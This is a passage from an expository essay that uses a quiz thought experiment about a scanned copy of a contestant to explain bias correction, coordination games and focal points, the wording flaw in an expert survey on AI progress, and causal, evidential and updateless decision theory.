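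Another remedy is to have the person stack the blocks slowly enough for the robot to imitate. Christiano develops this idea in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, but it only works if the original adjusts to the copy, and the contestant in the quiz doesn't.

### Who should make the correction?

The gambler can correct the copy's replies himself, and he is often better able to do so because he can check them against the contestant's past answers. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) describes a Bayesian approach to advice with the same division of work, in which the expert announces a probabilistic opinion and the listener has to fit it consistently into his own beliefs.

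What the listener already believes affects how much correction he needs. An expert is well calibrated if, for instance, events to which the expert gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* examines whether this matters to a decision maker, and suggests that calibration can't usefully be defined without reference to the decision maker. If that is right, a copy that doesn't know what the gambler knows can't fully correct its reply for him.

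Forecasters at NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, correct their models in much the same way. They use a method called model output statistics (MOS) to remove some of the systematic bias from a numerical weather model's output. According to NOAA's *What is MOS?*, the method needs a long historical record of good quality, and it needs new equations and a new sample whenever the weather model changes.

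Correcting the copy's replies using a short record of its errors can make forecasts worse. Suppose the copy's price estimates are on average £3 higher than the contestant's, and the differences have a standard deviation of £15. If the gambler estimates this bias from *n* old questions, his estimate will typically be off by £15/√*n*. Subtracting the estimated bias from the copy's replies improves his forecasts on average only if this error is smaller than £3, which takes more than 25 questions. With fewer than 25, he would do better on average to leave the replies alone, even though they are too high.

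A correction can help even when the exact size of the error is unknown. If the copy's answer would be £10 higher than the contestant's, subtracting any amount between zero and £20 brings it closer, while subtracting more than £20 leaves it further off than making no correction.

For a choice between named options, the gambler should look at what the contestant said each time the copy gave a particular reply. Suppose the copy called 40 old paintings forgeries. If the contestant called 26 of them genuine, he should read the copy's "forgery" as a forecast of "genuine". If she called only 14 of them genuine, he should leave the reply as it is. The copy's errors run in the same direction in both cases, but they change the forecast only in the first, where they make up more than half of the 40 replies. This count also reflects how far the copy has already used the base rate, so the gambler doesn't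 need to know its λ.

### Correcting the same error twice

If the copy and the gambler both correct for the copy's bias, they will overcorrect. Suppose the contestant will answer £100 to a question about a price. The copy's answers are 10 per cent too high, so its uncorrected answer is £110. Having learned about the bias, it divides by 1.1 and replies £100. The gambler has found the same bias in his record, so he also divides by 1.1 and bets on £91. Either correction would have been accurate by itself, but together they replace a £10 overestimate with a £9 underestimate.

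This mistake is easy to make because the gambler's record may have been good when he compiled it. NOAA's *Sometimes the MOS assumptions can be violated when a model changes* describes a similar risk in weather forecasting. New physics in a model may change its bias, and the relationships used to correct its forecasts may then change too. A copy that has started to correct itself is also a changed model, so the gambler needs a new record for it.

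The copy's correction in this example may not be a second-order answer. If the contestant judges prices accurately and the scan made the copy read them high, dividing by 1.1 is part of working out the right price. The copy's best answer is £100, and so is hers. Suppose instead that the contestant reads prices high and the scan removed that fault. The copy's best answer is still £100, but she will say £110, and a copy that knows this should reply £110. That reply is a second-order answer, because the copy thinks £110 is the wrong price. In both cases, a gambler who also corrects the copy's reply will spoil the forecast.

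The British government faces a similar problem when it estimates the cost of public projects. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* starts from the finding that project appraisers tend to be too optimistic. It tells them to adjust their estimates explicitly, using data from past or similar projects, and supplies percentage uplifts for cases where they have nothing better. isurv's *Construction contingencies in infrastructure*, discussing the HS2 railway, explains that appraisers start with the upper uplift and then consider whether the project has already dealt with the causes of optimism. A gambler using a partly corrected copy could likewise adjust only for the bias that remains.

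The simplest option is for the copy to tell the gambler whether it has made a correction. If it can't, it has to guess whether he will make one. In the price example, the error is £10 if neither of them corrects and £9 if both do, so the copy should correct only if it thinks he probably won't.

The copy can check two conditions before it gives up its best answer. First, it should know which way the contestant's answer is likely to differ, and either roughly by how much or at least that the difference is large enough to make another option more likely. Second, it should have good reason to think that nobody else is making the same correction and that it hasn't already made it earlier in its own reasoning. A copy meets both conditions if it knows about the stamps on the backs of paintings and its gambler takes its replies at face value. Knowing only that it came out of a cheap scanner isn't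 enough, because that doesn't tell the copy which way the contestant's answer is likely to differ.

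## What changes when the original also tries to match the copy?

Suppose somebody tells the contestant about the bet, and she decides to help the gambler win it. She and the copy now each get a point if their answers match, but they can't talk beforehand. The copy can no longer treat her answer as fixed, because she is also trying to match the copy's answer.

In the clock question, a copy that measures 10 should answer 8 for itself and predict 6.4 for a contestant who only wants the truth. But a contestant who wants to match the copy will make the same correction and multiply her own measurement by 0.64. The copy expects that measurement to be about 8, so it should now reply 5.12. She can work this out too and will lower her answer again.

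If she multiplies her measurement by *v*, the copy's best reply is to multiply its own by 0.8*v*. As each adjusts to the other, the replies to a measurement of 10 shrink from 8 to 6.4, 5.12, 4.10, 3.28 and so on, and the twentieth is 0.12. The replies stop shrinking only at zero, where both say the clock is right whatever they measured. Their answers then match perfectly, but the gambler learns nothing about the clock.

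Whether the copy and the contestant follow the argument equally far matters more than how far they follow it. The average squared difference between their answers is 1.28 if both give their best answers, but 3.2 if one does and the other says zero. A copy that follows the argument to its end and says zero therefore does worse than one that gives its best answer, unless the contestant has followed the argument to its end too.

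### A stake in the truth

Most people in this position would also care at least a little about being right. Let *w* be the weight that each player puts on agreement and 1 − *w* the weight on truth. If *a* is a player's answer, *b* the other player's answer and θ the true error of the clock, each player wants to minimize

(1 − *w*)(*a* − θ)² + *w*(*a* − *b*)².

The best reply is a weighted average of two numbers, the player's estimate of the truth and the player's forecast of the other's answer:

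*a* = (1 − *w*) × (expected θ) + *w* × (expected *b*).

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) derives this rule for a large population in which everyone wants to be close to both the truth and everyone else. The idea comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average choice. To win, a reader should pick the faces that other readers will pick, while those readers are also trying to predict everyone else's choices.

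To find where two such players settle, suppose that both multiply their measurements by the same number *m*, and let *k* be the weight a measurement deserves as evidence, in this case 0.8. A copy that measures *x* estimates the truth as *kx*. It also expects the contestant to measure *kx*, so it expects her to answer *mkx*. Its best reply is then (1 − *w*)*kx* + *wmkx*. Neither player wants to change if this equals *mx*, which gives

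*m* = (1 − *w*)*k* / (1 − *wk*).

Morris and Shin reach the same formula in different notation and show that there is no other equilibrium. This is what it gives for the clock:

| Weight on agreement | Multiplier | Reply to a measurement of 10 | Average squared difference between the replies | Average squared error of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 8.0 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
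| 0.9 | 0.286 | 2.9 | 0.16 | 2.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.038 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

If the original cares equally about being accurate and matching the copy, it loses surprisingly little accuracy. Its reply falls from 8 to 6.7, and its average squared error rises by about a ninth. The reply mostly stops reflecting the measurement only when the original cares almost entirely about matching the copy.

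In the bottom row, zero is one of many possible answers. If the players aim only to agree, they can match perfectly by both saying zero, 37, or any other fixed number. None of these answers depends on the clock, and neither player can gain by changing their answer while the other keeps the same one.

Even a small incentive to be accurate makes such an arrangement unstable. Suppose *w* is 0.99 and the copy expects the contestant to say 37. Its own estimate is 8, so its best reply is 36.71. The contestant will also move her answer towards her own estimate, so each can expect a slightly lower number from the other and has a reason to lower their own again. The only stable answer uses the multiplier in the table, which is small but not zero, so the reply still depends on the measurement.

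A gambler who knows *w* and *k* can undo the shrinkage. When *w* is 0.5, he can divide a reply of 6.67 by 0.667 to learn that the copy measured 10. This works in theory for any *w* below 1, but in practice it fails well before *w* reaches 1 because people round their answers. When *w* is 0.99, a copy that reports whole minutes will say zero for every measurement between −13 and 13.

### Information they both have

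In the clock question, both players shift their answers towards zero because both know that the show's clocks are right on average. Like the investor guessing average opinion, a player who wants to match the other gives extra weight to what they both know.

In another round, suppose the clocks could be wrong by any amount, and zero is no more likely than any other error. Each player measures with a noise variance of 1, as before. With no other information, they report what they measured, with an average squared error of 1. Now suppose a repairman labels each clock with his own estimate of its error, which has a noise variance of 4, and both players can read the label.

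A player who only wanted the truth would give the label a weight of 20 per cent, which would cut the average squared error from 1 to 0.8. Players who put a weight of 0.9 on agreement will give it 71 per cent, and their average squared error will rise to 2.12, more than double what it would be without the label, even though the label is honest and informative. The repairman would need to get the variance of his errors below 1.25 before his labels made these players' replies more accurate than no labels at all.

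This is the main result of Morris and Shin, who had central banks in mind. When a central bank publishes a rough estimate, even rational traders rely on it partly because they expect others to, so any error in it affects everyone's decisions. The danger is greatest when traders have good private information, because they lose more by neglecting it.

However, Morris and Shin count only accuracy as a benefit to society, because in their model the gains and losses from competing to guess what others will do cancel out. The gambler has bet on agreement, so he benefits from the label, which cuts the average squared difference between the two replies from 2 to 0.16.

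A copy and its original share everything the contestant knew and believed before the scan, and both know this. If both want to match, each has a reason to rely on those old beliefs and to discount anything learned since. So a contestant who read after the scan that a clock of this make runs fast will partly ignore that if the copy can't know it.

### Why Canberra is different

Honest answers are much more stable in the quiz than with the clock, because nobody can shade an answer of Canberra partway towards Sydney. When the copy and the contestant differ only by random errors and both give their best answers, neither can gain by answering differently, however much they care about agreement. With the clock, each has a reason to shade its answer as soon as agreement has any weight.

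Best answers are not the only stable arrangement, though. If both players always say "Sydney", they match every time, while two players who each give the core answer 80 per cent of the time match on only 65.3 per cent of questions. A stake in the truth can break up the Sydney arrangement, but it has to be a large one. Suppose a match earns *w* points, a correct answer earns 1 − *w*, and the core answer is the true one. The copy has arrived at Canberra, which it thinks is 80 per cent likely to be right, with 6.7 per cent for Sydney. If it expects the contestant to say "Sydney", then

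"Sydney" earns *w* + 0.067(1 − *w*), and "Canberra" earns 0.8(1 − *w*).

Answering "Canberra" is better only if *w* is below about 0.42. If both players were certain that Canberra is the capital, the limit would rise only to 0.5. Above 0.5, both could keep answering "Sydney" despite knowing it is wrong, and neither could do better by changing only their own answer.

The players would first have to settle on Sydney without speaking. Sydney is the most famous city on the list, but Canberra comes first, and a player looking for something that stands out might notice either fact. If each player independently picks one of these two rules, at least 78 per cent of such players must pick the same one for the rules to produce more matches than best answers do. The true answer has an advantage because the host has asked for it. Two good geographers who give the core answer 95 per cent of the time already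 match on 90 per cent of questions, so they have little to gain from using a rule like these.

### Naming a flower

If the host says "name a flower" and pays the players only for agreeing, no answer is more correct than another. Thomas Schelling made such problems famous in 1960. He argued that people can often coordinate without communicating by finding a focal point, an answer that stands out for reasons that may have nothing to do with its merits.

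Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguish three ways an option can stand out. An option has *primary salience* if it is what comes to a player's mind, and *secondary salience* if the player expects it to come to other people's minds. It has *Schelling salience* if the player finds it by looking for a rule that singles out one option and would lead both players to the same option if both used it.

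The three can give different answers when the copy is asked for a positive whole number. The copy may think of 23 because the contestant grew up at number 23. It may expect most people to think of 7. It may also notice that "the smallest" picks out exactly one number and answer 1, even if hardly anybody would name 1 when asked for any number they liked.

To see which of these people use, Mehta and colleagues put the same open questions to two groups. One group answered freely, and each person in the other tried to match an unseen partner. Answers in the second group matched much more often than in the first, which wouldn't have happened if its members had merely reported what came to mind. Primary salience therefore can't fully explain their answers, but the result doesn't show whether they were guessing what others would think of or following a rule. Both methods give the same answer when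 the most popular free answer is also the one people would reach by following a sensible rule, as "rose" may well be among flowers.

The difference matters more for strangers than for copies. Suppose 40 per cent of people asked to name a flower say "rose", 20 per cent say "tulip", 15 per cent say "daisy", and the remaining 25 per cent are split equally among ten other flowers. Two strangers who each say the first flower they think of will match about 23 per cent of the time. If one of them switches to "rose", they will match 40 per cent of the time, and if both do, they will always match.

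Now suppose that one of the two is a copy of the other, and that the same flower comes to both their minds first 70 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, their first thoughts are as unrelated as those of strangers. The copy thinks of a foxglove. If the original is going to say the first flower she thinks of, "foxglove" has a 71 per cent chance of matching and "rose" only 12. The copy should therefore say "foxglove", even though it knows that roses are more popular. "Rose" would be the better guess only if their first thoughts coincided less than about 27 per cent of the time.

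If the contestant is also trying to match, she may say "rose" herself, and then the copy should too. They match every time if both say "rose", and 77 per cent of the time if both say their first thought. Either arrangement is stable once both players have adopted it, so the copy has to judge whether she will trust their similarity and say her first thought, or look for a more obvious answer. How far it can settle that by examining its own reasoning is a separate problem.

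### Guessing in steps or choosing as a team

*Cognitive hierarchy theory* is one of two proposed explanations of how people find focal points. It describes players who reason in steps. Players at the bottom pick whatever appeals to them. A player one step up predicts those picks and replies to them, and a player two steps up replies to a mixture of both kinds of player. With the clock, each further step changes the reply, but with flowers the reply soon stops changing. If most players at the bottom pick "rose", players one step up also say "rose", which gives everyone above them more reason to say it.

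In *team reasoning*, a player instead asks "what should *we* do?", works out which rule would serve the pair best if both followed it, and then does their part. The player does not predict anyone's unreflective choice.

Suppose both players have to choose the same place from Paris, Rome, Venice and Slough, an English commuter town. A player who reasons in steps asks which place people like best and may say "Paris". A player who reasons as part of a team may notice that opinion will divide over the three famous cities and that Slough is the odd one out, and so say "Slough" without expecting anyone to like it best.

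The two theories also give different advice about Canberra. Suppose the copy and the contestant both know the capital, but each believes most people's first thought is Sydney. If each starts from the other's first thought, both will say "Sydney". This second-order answer produces a match, but both know it is false. A team reasoner would look for a rule that suits them both. "Answer the question correctly" is an obvious candidate when both are likely to know the answer, so team reasoning favors the best answer here. It no longer does so on questions too hard for the pair, where an arbitrary rule such as "say the first option" would produce more matches.

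Reasoning in steps doesn't always lead away from the best answer. When the contestant's unreflective answer is her honest one, and the copy differs from her only by random errors, the copy returns to its own answer after one step of prediction.

Bardsley and colleagues tested the theories against each other in two experiments in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. From these results and questionnaires, they concluded that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. A copy therefore can't assume that its original will always reason the same way when she tries to match somebody.

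Experiments with ordinary people give only weak support to the idea that a copy and its original would naturally think as a team, since people who feel closer to their partner are only slightly more likely to choose as team reasoning recommends. Focal points also work most reliably when neither player minds which option they agree on. If the contestant wants to say "Paris" because the prize is a holiday there, while the copy gains more from "Rome", they no longer have a pure matching problem, and an obvious option may not be enough to get them to give the same answer.

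### A panel asked to predict itself

A survey of AI experts shows how easily people confuse what they believe with what they expect others to say. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts about AI progress through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one question, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

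The institute's report at first presented the replies as the experts' own probabilities, with the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance. The summary quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) likewise gives a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A footnote in the report described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

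A belief about AI and a forecast of the panel can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 10 per cent likely. She expects 80 per cent of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens, and 15 per cent to say so even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5 per cent.

That is more than twice her own probability of rapid progress. A colleague who thinks rapid progress is 21.5 per cent likely, and who trusts the whole panel to recognize it, will give the same reply, so nobody can tell from the replies that the two experts disagree.

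The best reply also depends on the scoring rule, as it did for the year of the Eiffel Tower. The institute scores this question by squared error, so the expert's best reply is 21.5. If it penalized each percentage point of error equally, her best reply would be 15, because she thinks there is a 90% chance that will be the share. Probably few panellists did this arithmetic during a long survey. At least one later said he had misread the question, and others may have given their own probability without noticing the difference.

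The institute asked about the panel because a count of panellists' choices can be checked, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A forecast that nobody can check is of little use for measuring accuracy. Ezra Karger of the institute also pointed out that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that it is still useful to ask them what their more open-minded colleagues will say. These are good reasons to ask for a second-order answer, but they don't make that answer the expert's own view.

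Connacher Murphy, also of the institute, defended another part of the wording. Panellists have to choose the scenario that matches best, so a scenario can be the best match even if some of its capabilities have not arrived. That answers the complaint that each scenario bundles too many claims, but it does not change the gap between the expert and the panel. The size of the gap is also hard to guess, because small changes in wording can have large effects. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites an earlier institute survey on existential risk in which a change of wording altered estimates by a factor of 750,000.

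After the criticism, the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The dispute concerned one question out of 18, and Karger thought it didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. But readers can't tell from the new wording which question each respondent had in mind.

Unlike the contestant, the LEAP panellists have not been promised payment in 2030 for agreeing with one another, but they may still have a slight motive to agree. An expert who forecast that many panellists would say "rapid" can improve her own score a little by saying it herself in 2030. One vote hardly changes the total on a large panel, so her honest opinion should easily outweigh that motive, though it might not on a panel of two.

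The simplest remedy is to ask two questions. The institute could ask each expert how likely rapid progress is, and then what share of the panel will say it happened. It could score the second answer in 2030 and use the first to learn what the expert believes. A gambler with a talkative copy can likewise ask it what the capital of Australia is, and then what the contestant will say.

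## Does it matter that copy and original choose by the same reasoning?

The copy and the contestant have nearly the same mind. If the copy thinks of a clever reason to change its answer, and the contestant also wants their answers to match, she may think of the same reason and find it just as convincing.

The copy would gain nothing by persuading itself to add 5 to every answer about the clocks, whether or not the contestant did the same. If both add 5, the average squared difference between their answers stays at 1.28, but the average squared error of each answer rises from 0.80 to 25.80. If only the copy adds 5, the average squared difference rises to 26.28.

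The same thing happens with cities. If both players work out an answer and then name the next city on the list, going back to the top after the last one, they still match on 65.3 per cent of questions. But if the core answer is the true one, each player is right 6.7 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent.

Even a sound correction can fail if both players make it. Suppose the copy reads prices £10 higher than the contestant does, and both know this. She reads a price as £100 and the copy reads it as £110. They will match if either the copy subtracts £10 or she adds £10, but if both correct, they swap numbers and are still £10 apart. They need a rule that mentions their roles, such as "the copy corrects and the original doesn't". They can follow it without talking, as long as each knows its own role and both think of the same rule.

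None of this is a problem in the first version of the quiz, where the contestant has never heard of the copy. A copy that has lost her scruple about accusing people of fraud can reply "genuine" for her sake. She won't make an opposite correction, because the copy's reasoning starts from a fact she doesn't know, so she can't repeat that reasoning.

### Three ways to treat the other player's choice

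When both players want to match, the copy has to assume something about the contestant while it compares its own options. The main decision theories differ on what it should assume.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges each option by what it would cause. The copy can't affect how the contestant answers, so it treats her rule for answering as fixed. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges each option by how well things would probably turn out, given that it chose that option. The copy therefore takes into account that shading its own answers is some evidence that she shades hers. Under *updateless decision theory*, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. An updateless copy therefore chooses a policy, and if it thinks the contestant decides in the same way, it chooses that policy for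 both of them.

The standard test case is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a version with two bank robbers, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora. In its simplest form, each twin gets 3 if both keep quiet and 2 if both testify. If only one testifies, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gets 2 more by testifying, so a causal reasoner testifies. But if the twins think so alike that they must make the same choice, the only possible results are 3 each and 2 each, so an evidential or updateless reasoner would keep quiet.

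### One rule for both players

The clock question contains a mild version of the same conflict. When both players put equal weight on truth and agreement, and each treats the other's rule as fixed, they settle on a multiplier of 0.667. Now suppose the copy chooses a single multiplier, *m*, for both players.

The average squared error of each answer is 4(1 − *m*)² + *m*². The two measurements differ only by their noise, which has a variance of 1 on each side, so the average squared difference between the answers is 2*m*². With half the weight on each, a player's average loss is

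½[4(1 − *m*)² + *m*²] + ½(2*m*²) = 2(1 − *m*)² + 1.5*m*².

This is smallest when 4(1 − *m*) = 3*m*, which gives *m* = 4/7, or about 0.571. The reply to a measurement of 10 then falls from 6.7 to 5.7, and each player's loss falls from 0.889 to 0.857.

The multipliers differ because of the noise in the *other* player's measurement. That noise is part of the difference between the two answers, but a player who changes only their own multiplier can't reduce it. A causal reasoner therefore ignores it and stops lowering the multiplier when 4(1 − *m*) = 2*m*. When one rule governs both players, lowering the multiplier reduces the noise in both answers, which adds the third *m*.

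| Weight on agreement | Multiplier, other's rule held fixed | Multiplier, one rule for both | Loss, other's rule held fixed | Loss, one rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.706 | 0.891 | 0.882 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.889 | 0.857 |
| 0.9 | 0.286 | 0.174 | 0.359 | 0.330 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A causal theorist can object that a multiplier of 4/7 is unstable. If the contestant uses 4/7, the copy's best multiplier is 0.629. By switching to it, the copy lowers its own loss from 0.857 to 0.841 and raises hers to 0.898. If the copy stays at 4/7, it accepts a higher loss to keep hers down, and nothing it does can cause her to do the same. The reply is that she can reason the same way, and if both keep switching to their best multiplier, both end up losing 0.889.

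Evidential and updateless reasoners can also disagree, because the copy usually chooses after measuring the clock. Suppose an evidential copy assumes that the contestant will use whatever multiplier it uses. After measuring 10, it would choose 0.756, because heavy shrinking would move its answer far from its estimate of the truth. After measuring 1, it would choose 0.282, because shrinking would then reduce accuracy only a little. But the contestant will have a different measurement, so the same reasoning would lead her to a different multiplier, and the copy's assumption would be false. An updateless copy avoids this by choosing one multiplier, 4/7, before it measures the clock.

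Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the advantage of choosing early with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Once she has drawn a low card, showing it looks best because she then loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Always showing low cards costs her an average of 50 cents per game, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

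The method works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. A damaged copy might discover a fault that the contestant never considered before the scan, and would then have no earlier plan to follow.

### Why the theories agree about Canberra

In the first version of the quiz, with symmetric errors and a point for an exact match, all three theories lead to the same reply, Canberra, because the contestant only wants to be right and the copy has concluded that the answer is Canberra.

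A copy that reasons causally treats the original's way of answering as fixed. The copy's own answer then has a 65.3 per cent chance of matching hers, and each other city has an 11.6 per cent chance. A copy that reasons evidentially gets the same figures, because its evidence about her is the answer it worked out. If it worked out Canberra, saying "Perth" doesn't make her any more likely to think of Perth. A copy that reasons updatelessly chooses a reply for each of the four answers it might work out, and the same comparison favors its own answer every time.

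The theories can differ again if the contestant also wants to match. Best answers are stable for two causal reasoners, but with enough weight on agreement, so is always saying "Sydney", and causal theory alone doesn't tell them which to choose. A single rule for both players can settle the matter. Let *w* be the weight on a match, and suppose the core answer is true and equally likely to be any of the four cities. Then

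best answers earn 0.653*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), and always saying "Sydney" earns *w* + 0.25(1 − *w*).

The players do better with best answers when *w* is below about 0.61. Above that, they would do better with a fixed city, but they would still have to settle on the same one.

### Not knowing which one you are

The copy in the quiz knows that it is a copy because the gambler tells it. Aaronson's solution to Newcomb's problem relies on a copy that doesn't know whether it is the copy or the original. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior, so an accurate predictor must be running another instance of you. If you are that instance, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. Aaronson can therefore take one box without believing that his choice changes the past.

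A reader of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor needs to foresee only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson's reply relies on choosers like the one who counts letters from summer camp, but many people would just think about the boxes. The same reader joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person accepted it.

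Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, makes the same argument, which he first wrote up twenty years earlier. As in his later paper, he assumes that the simulated chooser cares about the real one, but he notes that the argument would also work if both meant to give the money to charity.

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that if you can't tell whether you are the copy or the original, you should give a probability of one half to being the copy. In his story, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon when he receives a message. The senders have made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base. They will torture the duplicate if the duplicate doesn't surrender. Elga thinks Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr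 Evil, which gives him a strong reason to surrender.

In Elga's argument, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads and then duplicate a sleeping man named Al, whatever the result.

1. When Al wakes up, he should think heads is 10 per cent likely.
2. Learning that he is Al shouldn't change this, because the duplication happens either way.
3. Suppose he learns instead that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This shouldn't change it either. He would have the same evidence if the researchers had used the coin to decide which of the two to wake, and waking up would then tell him nothing about the coin.

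The alternative to "heads and I am Al" is "tails and I am Al" in the second step and "tails and I am the duplicate" in the third. Heads has a probability of 10 per cent against either alternative, so the two alternatives must be equally likely. A similar calculation gives the same result for heads.

The third step is the controversial one. Elga limits the conclusion to agents in the same world whose situations feel exactly alike, so it doesn't imply that you should give even odds to being a brain in a vat. It also doesn't cover a copy that knows it is a copy, or one that notices it has no memories of Australia when it knows the contestant does. A fault the copy can't notice doesn't help it tell whether it is the copy or the original.

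In the quiz, this uncertainty wouldn't change the reply. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be the contestant, who earns a point for being right, or the copy, who earns one for matching her. Both follow the same policy. If they give their best answers, the expected score is (0.8 + 0.653)/2, or 0.727. If they always say "Sydney", it is (0.25 + 1)/2, or 0.625.

### Can causal reasoning reach the best policy?

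Cooper and colleagues ask whether uncertainty about being a copy can always lead a causal reasoner to the policy it would have chosen in advance. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser who thinks there is an even chance of being the simulation expects $499,500 more from taking one box. This is half of the million it gains if it is simulated, minus half of the $1,000 it gives up if it is real.

They then consider a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. He might toss a coin, simulate the chooser on tails and fill the box at random on heads. Philosophers disagree about how likely the chooser is to be the simulation. "Halfers" keep even odds on the coin and split the chance of tails equally between the simulated and the real chooser, which gives a quarter. "Thirders" count the possible choosers, one on heads and two on tails, which gives a third. Taking one box is better by about $249,000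 for a halfer and $333,000 for a thirder.

The disagreement matters when the predictor is barely better than chance. If he is right with probability *R*, the advance policy of taking one box is better when

1,000,000*R* > 1,000,000(1 − *R*) + 1,000,

which means *R* must be above 50.05 per cent. A causal reasoner breaks even when the chance of being the simulation is one in 1,001. A predictor can be right 50.05 per cent of the time by simulating one chooser in a thousand and guessing the rest. A thirder would then put the chance of being the simulation at exactly one in 1,001, so a thirder who reasons causally switches to one box at the right moment. A halfer would put it at one in 2,000 and keep taking both boxes until the predictor's accuracy reached about 50.1 per cent.

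Earlier work showed that causal reasoning combined with thirding is compatible with the best advance policy when all the dependence comes from exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extend this to agents who are only similar. In one of their examples, Theodora's chance of keeping quiet rises with Dorothea's, but only from one-sixth to five-sixths. Dorothea can model Theodora as someone who runs three simulations of Dorothea, takes the majority choice, and then does the opposite one time in six. In the full version, Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget and has to decide twice. With three simulations for each decision, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should think she has a one-in-seven chance of being the real one.

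Reasonable beliefs about who one is can lead a causal reasoner to the best policy, at least through closer and closer approximations, whenever a small change in one agent's policy produces only a small change in the others'. If the others' behavior can jump, in some cases no such beliefs will always lead the reasoner to the best policy. Even where the method works, it shows only that a causal reasoner could settle on the best policy, and there may be worse policies it could settle on too.

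In his 2026 analysis of Newcomb's problem, Neal argues that causal decision theory gives the right answer without being changed to agree with rival theories. If the predictor simulates his thoughts, he takes one box, because his choice may cause it to be filled. If the predictor relies on statistics about people like him, he takes both, even when the predictions are accurate enough that an evidential reasoner would take one. He reasons the same way about the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything it expects to act exactly as it does, including a prediction, but this is hard to accept when the prediction comes from a table of statistics by age group.

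Causal theorists can also accept much of the case for a common rule. If the copy and the contestant could bind themselves to 4/7 before the round, a causal reasoner would do so, because the agreement would *cause* both of them to shrink their answers. But causal theorists reject acting as if the two had made an agreement when they hadn't.

The simulation argument fails if the simulated chooser cares only about itself. Armstrong (2017) shows in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that identical agents can decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or care about each other. He also notes that a halfer who reasons evidentially generally makes the same decisions as a thirder who reasons causally. An outsider who sees only an agent's choices therefore can't tell which decision theory or probabilities it uses.

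### How similar does a copy have to be?

Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its "logical control", but that its control over approximate copies "should drop off sharply" as the correlation weakens. They leave open how this would work. The idea seems to conflict with Newcomb's problem, where an evidential reasoner takes one box even if the predictor's accuracy is only slightly above 50.05 per cent.

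The two are compatible because the similarity needed depends on the stakes. In Newcomb's problem, the possible gain is a thousand times the possible cost, so taking one box has to raise the chance of the million by only a tenth of a percentage point. In the twins' dilemma, suppose each twin has a probability *R* of matching the other's choice, whatever that choice is. Keeping quiet earns Dorothea 3*R* on average, and testifying earns 5(1 − *R*) + 2*R*, so keeping quiet is better only if *R* is above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent.

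With the clock, the degree of similarity makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose that whenever the copy changes its multiplier by a small amount, the contestant's changes by a fraction *s* of that amount. With equal weight on truth and agreement, the copy then settles on a multiplier of

*m* = 4/(6 + *s*).

The right multiplier is 0.667 if the players choose independently, 0.656 if *s* is a tenth, 0.615 if it is a half, and 0.571 if they always move together, so a copy that badly misjudges its similarity to the contestant will still choose a multiplier fairly close to the right one.

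It also matters how the copy differs from the original. Neal points out in his 2006 paper that a predictor could have quite a high error rate and still pose Newcomb's problem, if the simulation is accurate and a careless assistant makes most of the mistakes afterwards. Those mistakes don't depend on how the chooser thinks. A simulation that goes wrong whenever a chooser thinks of one particular argument is more of a problem, because a chooser who thinks of that argument might expect to beat the predictor.

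The same is true of the copy. If the scan makes it err at random on one question in five, its policy is intact, even though the two players' answers will often differ. If the scan instead removes its ability to follow an argument about shared reasoning, its answers about geography might never be affected, but it would use a different rule from the original as soon as both players were trying to match. How often their answers match is therefore a poor guide to whether they choose their rules in the same way.

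### When both players share one payoff

The copy could gain by departing from 4/7 because the two players had separate payoffs. Switching to 0.629 reduced the copy's loss by 0.016 but increased the contestant's by 0.041. If both players wanted to minimize the *sum* of their losses, neither would have a reason to switch.

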